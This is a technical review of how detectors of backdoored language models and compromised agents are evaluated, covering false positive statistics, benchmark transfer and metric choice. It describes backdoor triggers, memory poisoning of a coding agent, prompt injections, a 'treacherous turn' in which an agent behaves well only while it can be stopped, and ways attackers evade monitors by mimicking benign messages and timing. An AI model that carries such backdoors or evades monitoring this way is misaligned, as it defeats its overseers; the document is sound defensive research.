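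Reese and colleagues tested existing detectors on weaker trojans that had failed the selection. Results on strong trojans were a good guide to results on weak ones in one round but not in another. In a question-answering round, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. In the April 2024 round, four detectors had a perfect AUROC on the official test set, but the worst of them did little better than chance on 12 models with weaker trojans.

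The way evaluators implant a backdoor can also leave clues that a careful attacker would avoid. One TrojAI trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". After training, the model completed the phrase whenever it saw "mercury", which made the trojan very easy to find. The evaluators later switched to triggers that changed the meaning of the response, for example by adding an advertisement after a correct answer.

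Recall also depends on which backdoors the evaluator thinks of. Bulut designed the weight summary around redirected web requests, and the LLM did much worse on some other changes:

| Backdoor | Flagged from the weight summary |
|---|---:|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Additional web request | 6 of 15 |
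| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |

Pooling all five gives a recall of 67% instead of 85%, and a different mix would change the figure again. The LLM also flagged only 2 of 16 updates with harmful changes proposed by another LLM. When the supplier had finetuned the model with LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, the LLM found none of 48 backdoors from the weights but found 41 by comparing outputs. Bulut did not test attackers who adapt to either check.

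It is even less clear whether implanted backdoors resemble harmful behaviour that nobody planted. TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an agent learns by itself to behave well only while someone can stop it. Ordinary training in their simple environments never produced this behaviour, though they could easily implant something similar. A detector that finds the implanted version might be recognising traces of the poisoned training, which a naturally learned version wouldn't have.

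Finally, an agent can have a backdoor even when the model it is built on is clean. Feng and colleagues tested an attack on the memory of a coding agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 92% of triggered tasks, and the agent's accuracy was 57%, close to the 59% without an attack. The attacker had not altered the model, so a check of its weights would correctly find no backdoor, but an evaluation of whole agents should count that result as a false negative.

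## Sample size, uncertainty and results that do not transfer

Tests of running agents, like tests of backdoor checks, are often too small to confirm a low false positive rate. An evaluator can calculate how much of the uncertainty in a published score comes from the size of the test. The rest comes from differences between the test and the deployment, such as a different language model, different tools or an attacker who has studied the detector. This uncertainty is harder to estimate and often much larger.

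### How many benign cases a low false positive rate needs

Suppose a detector raises no false alarm on n independent benign cases. Its false positive rate f may still be above zero, because such a detector passes all n cases with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

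*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the same formula for side effects that no patient has had. For larger samples, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − f is about −f when f is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30.

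| Benign cases, none flagged | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 benign cases with no false alarms to show that a false positive rate is below 0.1%. With one false alarm, the number rises to about 4,700, and with two, to about 6,300. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a false alarm. The evaluator would need about 19,000 cases to give it an 80% chance of demonstrating a rate below 0.1%.

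Many tests are far smaller. Arai (2026), in *Simulation Study on the Proposed Multi-Agent Backdoor Detection System*, reports "perfect detection with zero false positives" and describes the accuracy as production-ready. The simulated system has three working agents and an auditor that checks their reasoning and actions. Arai tested it on five attacks and five benign tasks. Two of the benign tasks resembled attacks, including a request for confidential files for an authorised review.

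With five benign tasks, the upper limit for the false positive rate is 45%. In the running example, a detector with that rate would flag 442 of the 980 benign agents, and its precision would be 4% even with perfect recall. Likewise, detecting five out of five compromised cases gives a lower limit of 55% for recall.

The five attacks may amount to one attack in five wordings, because all of them set off the same five warnings with the same confidence score, 0.99. The reported average execution time of 0.00 milliseconds suggests that no language model was running. Arai calls the results preliminary and lists the lack of real-world tests and the narrow range of attacks as limitations.

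### Exact intervals for small tests

If the detector flags x of n cases, the same reasoning gives a limit on each side. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer flags would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. Both come from the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k flags is

P(X = k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × fᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, provided that the cases are independent.

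*Detecting Shadow AI* gives exact intervals for precision and recall. Its positives are unsanctioned agents rather than compromised ones, but the statistics are the same. The researchers ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 benign workloads on one Windows computer. They compared their tool, Agent Detector, with two rules that flag programs for having a web connection and running a command shell. One rule considers only script interpreters such as Python, while the other considers any program. The intervals for the false positive rate in this table are calculated from the published counts:

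| Detector | Agents found | 95% interval for recall | Benign workloads flagged | 95% interval for FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 0 of 9 | 0–34% |
| Interpreter rule | 9 of 12 | 43–95% | 4 of 9 | 14–79% |
| Any-program rule | 10 of 12 | 52–98% | 4 of 9 | 14–79% |

The paper concludes that the test is too small to rank the detectors because their intervals overlap. Overlap alone is a weak reason, since all the detectors were tested on the same 21 cases. Agent Detector and the interpreter rule disagree on seven of them, and Agent Detector is right on all seven. If each were equally likely to be right when they disagree, a result this one-sided would happen about once in 64 tests.

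The researchers' choice of cases is a better reason for caution. Three of the benign workloads are "behavioural twins", which act exactly like an agent but connect to a service that has nothing to do with AI. The two rules can't tell twins from agents, so adding more twins would raise their false positive rate further. Another benign workload had set off a false alarm in an earlier version of Agent Detector. The researchers used that workload to correct the tool and acknowledge that it is no longer a fair test.

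### Why repeated runs and messages count for less

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, the researchers ran each workload five times but counted it once, using the result of the majority of its runs, because repeated runs of the same workloads reveal little about how the detector would treat a new one. With no false alarms on the nine benign workloads, the one-sided upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 28%. Counting all 45 benign runs separately would have lowered that limit to 6.4%.

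The repeated runs weren't independent. One agent contacted its language model at regular intervals, and Agent Detector scanned at nearly the same moments in every run, so it kept catching the same part of the agent's cycle. It found the agent in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights, but the rights didn't cause the difference. When the researchers scanned at 40 random moments instead, the tool reported the agent 15 times (38%).

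Steps from one run share a task, a model and a history. Agents in one system may share a prompt and read the same messages, so one odd but harmless message can set off alarms for several of them. Suppose n cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. They then carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 3,000 steps from 100 runs and a correlation of 0.1, that is 769 cases, and the upper limit after a test without false alarms is 0.39% instead of 0.1%. If all the verdicts in a run agree, only the 100 runs count and the limit is 3%. A test without false alarms can't reveal ρ, so the safe choice is to count runs.

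Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on inputs like the ones agents receive, flagged none of Liu's 339 benign AgentDojo outputs. If the outputs were independent, the upper limit on its false positive rate would be 0.9%. But they came from only 97 tasks, so the detector could block up to 3.0% of tasks.

Once a test has produced some false alarms, a cluster bootstrap can measure the uncertainty in the false positive rate without assuming that messages in a conversation are independent. The evaluator draws whole conversations at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then calculates the false positive rate. The evaluator repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

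*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) uses this method, with 1,000 draws, to evaluate detectors that monitor messages between agents. One detector, the language model Gemma 4 12B, flagged 57 of 500 benign messages, a false positive rate of 11.4% with an interval from 8.7% to 14.5%. Treating the messages as independent gives almost the same interval, because the 1,000 test messages came from 946 conversations.

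Clustering mattered much more in the second test, which had 957 messages in only 100 conversations. A check for suspicious behaviour, such as bursts of messages and repeated probing, flagged 150 of 668 benign messages, or 22.5%. The interval runs from 14.9% to 30.6%, about two and a half times as wide as it would be if the messages were independent. The 668 messages give about as much precision as 110 independent ones.

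Even the wider interval doesn't account for the mix of benign conversations in the test. The check flagged all 25 benign conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question, and none of the other 25. Its false positive rate per conversation was 50% because the researchers had included equal numbers of the two kinds. To estimate the rate in their own deployment, an operator would need to know how common such repetition is among their agents.

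The bootstrap also fails when a test has no false alarms, because resampling the same data can never produce one. In the first test, the behavioural check flagged none of the 500 benign messages, and Gosmar and Dahl report an interval from 0% to 0%. The exact upper limit is 0.6% if the messages are independent. Both figures are far below the 22.5% in the second test, because most conversations in the first test had only one message, which gave the check almost nothing to examine.

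### Detectors trained on one language model

A confidence interval reflects uncertainty about cases like those tested, so it can't be used to predict performance on a different kind. Before training the combined detector described earlier, Sanna trained a separate detector for each of the six language models and tested each on all six. Average accuracy was 92.7% on traces from the model a detector had been trained on and 49.2% on traces from the others. With equal numbers of benign and backdoored traces, an accuracy near 50% means a detector flags both at about the same rate.

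Each test set had 40 traces, which is enough to show such a large drop but too few for finer comparisons, because a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction. A detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 54.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Guessing could easily match that score, so it is weak evidence for Sanna's suggestion that models from one company share behavioural patterns.

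The drop probably comes from features whose normal values differ between models. For half of the ten timing features, the standard deviation across models was at least 80% of the mean. Sanna says the timings may also reflect each provider's hardware and network. If so, moving an agent to a different server could make the detector less accurate even if the language model stayed the same.

Training one detector on traces from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%, and also giving it the name of the model that produced each trace raised it to 90.6%. The second gain is about two traces across six test sets of 40, so the model's name may not help. Neither figure measures how the detector would perform on a seventh model. An evaluator could estimate that by training on traces from five models, testing on the sixth, and repeating this for each model in turn.

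### When the ranking survives and the threshold doesn't

Sanna reports accuracy for these tests but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether the detectors lost the ability to rank traces or their thresholds were in the wrong place. Fernandez Arias and colleagues report both F1 and AUROC for their two sets of tools. One set searches a company database and returns tables, while the other gets weather, news and geographical data from online services. Their gradient-boosting classifier uses 22 statistics of the text, including how random the characters look.

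| Training data | Test data | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both sets of tools | Other runs with both sets | 0.988 | 0.886 |
| Both sets of tools | New tasks with both sets | 0.983 | 0.891 |
| Database | Online services | 0.896 | 0.647 |
| Online services | Database | 0.864 | 0.000 |

The classifier's performance dropped on new tools but not on new tasks. In the last row, an F1 of zero means that the classifier flagged no successful attacks, but it still ranked successful attacks above safe runs in 86% of pairs.

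This can happen if every score falls by the same amount. AUROC stays the same, but all the attacks may end up below the threshold. The next table shows this for the detector in the running example, with the threshold unchanged and again assuming that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Change in all scores | AUROC | Recall | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.98 | 90% | 5% |
| Down by one standard deviation | 0.98 | 61% | 0.4% |
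| Down by three standard deviations | 0.98 | 4% | below 0.001% |
| Up by one standard deviation | 0.98 | 99% | 26% |

An operator can correct a misplaced threshold by resetting it on benign runs of the new system. But this would only partly repair the classifier that Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested, because its ranking had also become worse. The share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 1.2% to 13.6%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.864. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, its recall would be only 46% at a false positive rate of 5%.

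Changing the language model inside a detector can have the same effect. With identical instructions and thresholds, Gemma 4 12B caught 84% of the attacks in Gosmar and Dahl's first test, and Qwen3 8B caught 43%. Gosmar and Dahl then used half of the conversations to choose a lower threshold for Qwen3 and tested it on the other half. Recall on that second half rose from 40% to 69%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Much of the difference between the models had come from how they scale their risk scores rather than from which attacks they can detect.

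Sometimes the ranking fails too, and moving the threshold can't fix that. Fernandez Arias and colleagues also tried anomaly detectors that learn only from clean runs. When these were moved from the online services to the database, they all had AUROCs below 0.5, which means they tended to rate safe runs as more suspicious than successful attacks.

### High recall on one benchmark and low recall on another

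Liu found an even larger drop for the detector PIGuard. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides them in emails, tables and answers about code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu chose a new threshold for each benchmark, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the drop. The table also covers τ-bench, which simulates retail and airline customer service.

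| Detector | Recall on BIPIA | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Default FPR on AgentDojo | Default FPR on τ-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

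The recall columns use a threshold with a false positive rate of 1%, and the last two columns use each detector's default threshold. Liu compared the rankings of all fifteen detectors using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the detectors identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For recall, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but choosing a detector by its recall on one benchmark would be a considerable risk.

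False positive rates transferred better, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. Roughly five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. The rates still changed a lot, as the rows for Prismor and ProtectAI v2 show. A benchmark of agents' tool outputs can therefore help an operator shortlist detectors, but it can't predict the number of false alarms. Tests on ordinary prose are even less useful. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails.

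Liu then searched the detectors' training data for text from the benchmarks. This was possible for only two of the fifteen, because too little is published about the others. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half. It contained none of the attacks in the test half, on which the 95.1% is based. PIGuard had therefore not memorised the test attacks, but it had learned from very similar ones in the same kinds of documents.

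Another comparison suggests that the form of the training examples matters more than the wording of the attacks. The attacks Liu inserted into τ-bench came from InjecAgent, and PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62, though only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. With only nine attacks in the second group, the small difference means little, but there is no sign that familiarity helped. Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, although its training data, which consisted partly of injections planted in documents and tool responses, included none of the attacks word for word.

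The search could find only exact copies, so paraphrased attacks may have gone unnoticed. An operator can avoid the problem by testing detectors on outputs from their own tools, which are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker who knows the detector can choose the attacks it detects least often or write new ones. Recall against a benchmark's fixed attacks is therefore an upper bound on recall against an attacker who adapts, apart from sampling error. Liu describes the detection rates in that evaluation as upper bounds for this reason.

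An attacker may be able to evade a detector with a known type of attack. Sheltron catches 57% of BIPIA's injections on average but only 16% of one group of attacks hidden in code. If that group serves the attacker's purpose, the relevant recall is 16%. Evaluations should therefore report recall for each type of attack as well as the average.

New attacks can lower recall further. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) studied defences that convert agents' messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text) and look for outliers, as Wang and colleagues' detector does. A score for how well the embeddings separate malicious from benign messages was about 0.94 against conspicuous attackers, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the malicious messages resembled benign ones. High accuracy in earlier tests may have shown only that those attackers were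 easy to recognise.

Behaviour-based detectors have a similar weakness. Sanna did not test adaptive attackers, and warns that an attacker who knows the detector's 51 features could imitate normal timing and tool use. A fairer test would let attackers study the detector and revise their attacks, and would report what they knew and how many attempts they had. The number of attempts matters even if attackers learn nothing between them. If each attack has an independent 90% chance of being caught, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten gets through.

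### When the false positive rate drifts

The false positive rate depends much less on the attacker, because evaluators can measure it on benign work. It changes when that work changes, sometimes for trivial reasons. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall at the default threshold. Sheltron, which accepts a label for the source of each text, flagged 4.4% of benign outputs on τ-bench when they were labelled as tool results and 85.6% of the same outputs when they were labelled "other". A new tool, a software update or a wrong setting could therefore cause many false alarms. Sanna recommends retraining detectors every quarter and after any major update to the language model.

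Attackers can still raise the rate by framing benign agents or by sending malicious messages that resemble benign ones. Zhang and colleagues note that when the two kinds of message look alike, a defence may remove the benign ones instead.

Operators can watch for drift by tracking the share of agents that the detector flags, which is close to the false positive rate when few agents are compromised. In the running example, a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 10% would increase the number of alarms from 67 to 116. Chance would usually change the number by only seven or eight, so operators would notice the increase immediately. With one check per agent per day, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would mean about two false alarms a day instead of one, and could take a week or two to notice. More alarms can also mean more attacks, so operators should investigate a sample of the alarms before raising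 the threshold.

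## Which metrics published evaluations report, and how to choose

An operator who wants to use a published detector has to start from the figures its developers chose to report, and few evaluations give enough of both detection metrics and outcome metrics. Detection metrics, such as recall and AUROC, describe the detector's verdicts. Outcome metrics, such as attack success and the share of correct answers, describe what happens to the whole system while the defence runs.

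### What seven defences report

Earlier sections introduced G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, INFA-Guard, AcMAS and ReAgent, five of the six defences compared here. The sixth, from *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), traces a group's final decision back to the agents behind it. A separate language model scores each message +1 if it contributed to the recipient's answer, −1 if it conflicts with that answer and 0 if it had little effect. The method passes these scores backwards from the last round, then flags an agent whose total differs from the others' by an average of at least 1.5.

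The seventh is AgentXposed, which Xie, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Who's the Mole?* (2025). It questions agents using a personality framework, then either removes a suspect or guides it back to its task. The table covers AgentXposed as two of the other papers tested it.

| Defence | Detection metrics | Outcome metrics | Compromised agents in the test | Attack-free runs with the defence on |
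|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, Wang and colleagues | "Recognition accuracy" | Attack success by round, accuracy of the group's vote | Share not stated | No |
| BlindGuard, Miao and colleagues | AUROC | Attack success by round, accuracy of the vote | Three per group | Yes, accuracy only |
| *INFA-Guard* | None | Attack success by round, majority-vote result | Share not stated | No |
| AcMAS, Xu and colleagues | Precision, recall, FPR, F1, AUROC | Attack success, task completion, right answers | 0–40%, averaged | Only as part of the average |
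| ReAgent, Li and colleagues | Miss rate (called "attack success"), FPR | Task success of the agents | Each rate uses one class, so the mix doesn't matter | Yes, inputs without the trigger |
| Monitor of Wu and colleagues | "Detection success" | Task accuracy, text quality | One of five or one of seven | In the main results, only with the defence off |
| AgentXposed, as tested in *INFA-Guard* and by Wu and colleagues | None | Attack success, majority-vote result, task accuracy | As in those two tests | No |

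Only AcMAS and ReAgent come with a false positive rate. Some of the other detection metrics are hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues report recognition accuracy above 75% in most tests with poisoned memory, and above 80% in groups whose agents play different roles, but they never define the metric. If it is the share of correct verdicts, how good a score is depends on the proportion of agents that are compromised. A detector that flags nobody scores 62.5% when three of eight agents are compromised and 87.5% when one is. If the metric is instead recall, the share of compromised agents recognised, a detector that flags everybody scores 100%.

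Wu and colleagues report a detection success rate of 91% for five equal agents and 93% for a group with two added reviewers. They say that when the monitor misses the attacker, it flags the agents that the attack affected most. If it flags exactly one of five agents in each run, a 91% success rate means that precision and recall are both 91% and that about 2.3% of the other agents are wrongly flagged. But an evaluator who also treats infected agents as compromised would count those flags as correct.

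This monitor needs a test without attackers more than most monitors do. Suppose all five agents are honest, and four agree while the fifth disagrees with them throughout. Each message between the dissenter and the others scores −1. Working backwards gives the dissenter a total of −1 and each of the others +1. The difference of 2 exceeds the threshold, so the monitor flags an honest agent that may be the only one with the right answer.

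### Working out what the figures leave out

BlindGuard's AUROC may not be what it seems. The defence flags the three highest-scoring agents, and the published areas appear to come from those verdicts instead of the scores. Suppose a group has eight agents, three of them compromised, and the defence catches h of the three. Recall is h/3 and the false positive rate is (3 − h)/5. For yes-or-no verdicts, the area under the ROC curve equals balanced accuracy:

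(h/3 + 1 − (3 − h)/5) / 2 = 1/5 + 4h/15

Averaging this formula over 60 tasks gives only multiples of 1/225, and nearly all the AUROCs in the main results are such multiples. Most of the attack success rates are multiples of 1/300, which fits 60 tasks with five other agents each. If this reading is right, a reader can recover the missing metrics. For example, BlindGuard's AUROC of 0.80 for prompt injections in a chain of agents would correspond to a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 15%. The AUROC would also describe one operating point, not the quality of the whole ranking.

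A reader can recover the test prevalence too, if an evaluation gives precision P, recall R and false positive rate f:

π / (1 − π) = P / (1 − P) × f / R

Xu and colleagues' figures for the CSQA questions imply that about 38% of agents were compromised in the G-Safeguard evaluation and about 50% in the AcMAS evaluation, although the actual share was at most 40%. Averaging precision over runs with different proportions of compromised agents could cause such a mismatch, and published counts would show whether it did.

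### Why the choices differ

Researchers often adopt a metric because an earlier paper used it. Miao and colleagues use the attacks of Wang and colleagues, and *INFA-Guard* reuses both those attacks and the definition of attack success. This makes a new defence easy to compare with older ones, but it also repeats any gaps in the first evaluation.

Some detectors produce only scores. Miao and colleagues compare several of these using AUROC and a fixed number of flags, so they don't have to choose a threshold for each. But this comparison gives little information about how a detector would behave with its own threshold.

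Other defences don't have to decide which agents are compromised, so recall can't be calculated for them. *INFA-Guard* includes comparisons with two such defences: Challenger, which lets agents question each other's answers, and Inspector, which adds a reviewer that corrects messages. Attack success and the group's final answer are the only measures that apply to both kinds of defence.

Li and colleagues focus on detection for a different reason. They argue that ReAgent preserves an agent's general performance because it monitors the agent without changing its weights. This is true of monitoring alone, but false alarms reduce performance once a defence halts tasks in response to them.

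The result is that one detector can have five incompatible records. These are the published figures for G-Safeguard:

| Evaluation | Figure for G-Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Recognition accuracy mostly above 75% |
| Miao and colleagues | AUROC 0.94–1.00, or 0.60–0.64 on a type of attack absent from its training |
| Xu and colleagues, synchronous tests | Recall 78–82%, FPR 20–26% |
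| Wu and colleagues | Detection success 87–89% |
| *INFA-Guard*, GPT-4o-mini agents | Attack success 7–32% after three rounds |

These evaluations also use different attacks and language models, so their results would probably disagree even if they all used one metric. Because they use different metrics too, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric.

### The case for outcome metrics

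Users care whether the system does its work and whether the attacker succeeds. An outcome metric measures both directly, and it can show when a defence makes either one worse.

*INFA-Guard* reports two such metrics. Attack success is the share of agents that act maliciously or answer wrongly. The second, which the paper calls the defence success rate, depends on the attack. For prompt injections and poisoned memory, it is the share of tasks on which the majority vote is right. For tool attacks, it is the share of cases in which most agents resist. The table shows both after three rounds of prompt injections on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini agents:

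| Defence | Attack success | Majority vote right |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 18.0% | 81.7% |
| AgentXposed, guiding suspects | 26.7% | 75.0% |
| AgentXposed, removing suspects | 35.7% | 65.0% |
| Challenger | 14.2% | 71.7% |
| G-Safeguard | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| INFA-Guard | 6.7% | 93.3% |

Both versions of AgentXposed did worse than no defence. Challenger reduced the share of misled agents but lowered the group's accuracy by ten points, so either outcome metric alone would have given the wrong impression.

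Wang and colleagues found a similar failure in their own defence, G-Safeguard. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced tool attacks, attack success was 3 to 8 points higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts.

Outcome metrics also work for tasks without a single right answer. Wu and colleagues had groups of agents answer general and medical questions and summarise conversations, then measured how closely the output matched reference texts. Attacks lowered this similarity by about 16% without the monitor and by less than 2% with it. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

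Evaluations should also report how many tokens a defense generates. In the *INFA-Guard* tests, AgentXposed's own language model generated about twice as many tokens as the agents it protected, while INFA-Guard's generated 9% as many as the agents.

### Why outcomes need detection metrics beside them

An outcome metric can show that a defence failed but rarely why. On GSM8K, AgentXposed may have removed benign agents, or it may have missed the attackers while its questions distracted the other agents. The first problem calls for a higher threshold, while the second requires a different detector. Reporting the false positive rate and recall would have distinguished the two. Wang and colleagues likewise give no recognition accuracy for tool attacks, which leaves the failure with Claude unexplained.

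The same gap affects successful defences. INFA-Guard has a step for withdrawing false alarms, and its training penalises the detector for marking isolated agents as infected. Both are meant to reduce false positives, but the paper tests each component by removing it and measuring attack success and the majority vote. These measurements can't show whether either component reduces false positives.

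Correcting the replies of flagged agents can hide poor detection. When INFA-Guard marks an agent as infected, GPT-4o rewrites its reply, and its instructions include giving the correct answer. In half of the tests, the agents run on the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The stronger model may well fix mistakes made by uninfected agents, so a false positive could raise the score. Rewriting the replies of randomly chosen agents would be a useful control.

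The two kinds of metric sometimes rank methods differently. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard and PREM (the general graph method that Xu and colleagues call PERM) against poisoned memory. In a chain of agents, BlindGuard had the higher AUROC, 0.82 against 0.61, but PREM had the lower attack success rate, 6% against 10%. If each test had 300 answers from other agents, that is 18 misled answers against 30. Chance may explain some of the disagreement, and so may the attacker's position, because an attacker at the start of a chain can reach more agents than one at the end. BlindGuard did better on both metrics in the tree and random networks.

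The final attack success rate also depends on the rate before the agents communicate. For their tool attacks, Wang and colleagues picked cases that had failed against GPT-4o-mini, so at round 0, before any communication in a chain, the attack success rate was only 3% for GPT-4o-mini agents, compared with 50% for Llama 3.1 70B. Comparing the two models' final rates would mostly measure this initial difference, so the change from round 0 is more informative.

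Small tests also make the results less certain. Most of the majority-vote results in *INFA-Guard* are multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 60 tasks per test. INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard on CSQA, 76.7% against 68.3%, would then be a difference of five tasks.

Detection metrics also have blind spots, as ReAgent shows. Its check of the agent's plan, meant to catch backdoors that alter both the agent's reasoning and its actions, runs after the agent has finished the task. ReAgent had a 4% miss rate on a database agent with such a backdoor, but the agent may already have deleted the rows by the time ReAgent raised an alarm.

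The other problem is reporting false positive rates for defences that don't flag anything. Li and colleagues compare ReAgent with two such defences, rephrasing the user's instruction and pruning the model's weights. Both have a false positive rate of zero because inputs without a trigger never set off the malicious behaviour, but neither stopped the backdoors. Their zero rates are no more informative than that of a detector that never raises an alarm.

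### How older security tests handle false alarms

Antivirus testers measure false alarms separately from protection. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, runs products on large collections of clean software, publishes the number of false alarms for each product, and gives a lower award to those with too many. It also estimates how widely people use each wrongly flagged program, since blocking a popular program does more harm. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, counts false alarms under "usability", which it scores alongside protection and performance.

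The US non-profit MITRE simulates intrusions and publishes which steps each security product detected. For years these evaluations concentrated on detection, but the 2024 round for enterprise products added harmless activity to count false positives.

Evaluators of agent defences could copy the antivirus tests almost unchanged. They would run a large set of ordinary tasks without an attacker, count the alarms and give more weight to those that stop important work.

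Academic papers have a weaker record. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Every paper had at least three, and more than half used unsuitable performance measures at least in part. The ten pitfalls also include neglecting the base rate.

Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for rare attacks, but warn that precision is misleading if the test contains too many attacks. This problem affects tests in which three in eight agents, or even one in seven, are compromised. Arp and colleagues suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient for such tests, but it also changes with prevalence, so recalculating precision for the expected prevalence seems better.

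### Matching the metric to the decision

No single metric suits every decision, so it helps to choose a primary metric to improve and a guard metric to keep within a limit. The last column lists what a reader needs to calculate other metrics.

| Decision | Primary metric | Guard metric | Figures to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank research methods | AUROC on a shared test set | Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | Score and label of every agent |
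| Isolate agents automatically | Share of attacks stopped before harm | Right answers lost when there is no attacker | The four counts, alarm times, task results with the defence on and off |
| Fill a human review queue | Compromised agents found within the reviewers' capacity | Precision at the expected prevalence | Recall and FPR at several thresholds, checks per day, minutes per alarm |
| Admit a third-party model | Recall for each type of backdoor | Upper limit of the FPR on clean models | Number of models by type and verdict, including undecided ones |

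Researchers comparing methods should calculate AUROC from scores rather than verdicts. The guard metric prevents a method from ranking first because of its performance at thresholds nobody would use.

For automatic isolation, the guard metric has to come from complete runs without an attacker. Evaluations still need the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) to show whether a poor outcome came from misses or false alarms.

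A review queue changes which setting is best. Suppose reviewers can handle 24 alarms a day. The running example's usual setting produces 67, of which 18 are real, so reviewers who take them in random order will find about six compromised agents. The strict setting, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, produces about 19 alarms, and 14 of them are real. The setting with the lower recall more than doubles the number of compromised agents found. (Reviewing the 67 alarms in order of score would do at least as well, since the strict setting's alarms are at the top of that list.)

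A developer who admits a model wants to know how risky it still is after passing the check. With prevalence π, the chance that a passed model has a backdoor is

(1 − R)π / ((1 − R)π + (1 − f)(1 − π))

In the running example, passing the check lowers this risk from 2% to 0.2%. But for a type of backdoor that the check can't detect, recall is zero and the risk stays at about 2%. An average recall over all types would hide this difference.

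The metric matters for setting the threshold too. Xu and colleagues choose AcMAS's threshold by maximising F1 on validation data, and describe this as equivalent to maximising R − f, known as the Youden index. The two can disagree sharply:

| Setting | R − f | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 2% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict (recall 70%, FPR 0.5%) | 0.695 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Usual (recall 90%, FPR 5%) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

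On a balanced validation set, the usual setting scores better on both criteria, but at 2% prevalence the strict setting has the better F1. An operator who cares about F1 therefore has to calculate it at the expected prevalence before choosing a threshold.

### A sample report

A useful evaluation report fits on one page. The sample below uses the running example and adds invented attack types, kinds of work and task results, which the example has lacked so far. The defence isolates the agents it flags.

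| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Unit | One verdict per agent after a day's work |
| Labelling rule | Attack agents, infected agents and agents with dormant backdoors all count as compromised |
| Test set | 1,000 agents, 20 compromised (2%) |
| Threshold | Set for a 5% FPR on a separate group of benign agents |
| Counts | 18 true positives, 2 false negatives, 49 false positives, 931 true negatives |
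| Recall | 90% (95% interval 68–99%) |
| Recall by attack | Injected instructions 10 of 10, poisoned memory 5 of 5, active backdoors 3 of 3, dormant backdoors 0 of 2 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% (95% interval 3.7–6.6%) |
| False positives by type of work | Ordinary work 27 of 900 (3%), work that resembles an attack 22 of 80 (27.5%) |
| Precision | 26.9% at 2% prevalence, 15.4% at 1%, 1.8% at 0.1% |
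| AUROC, from scores | 0.98 |
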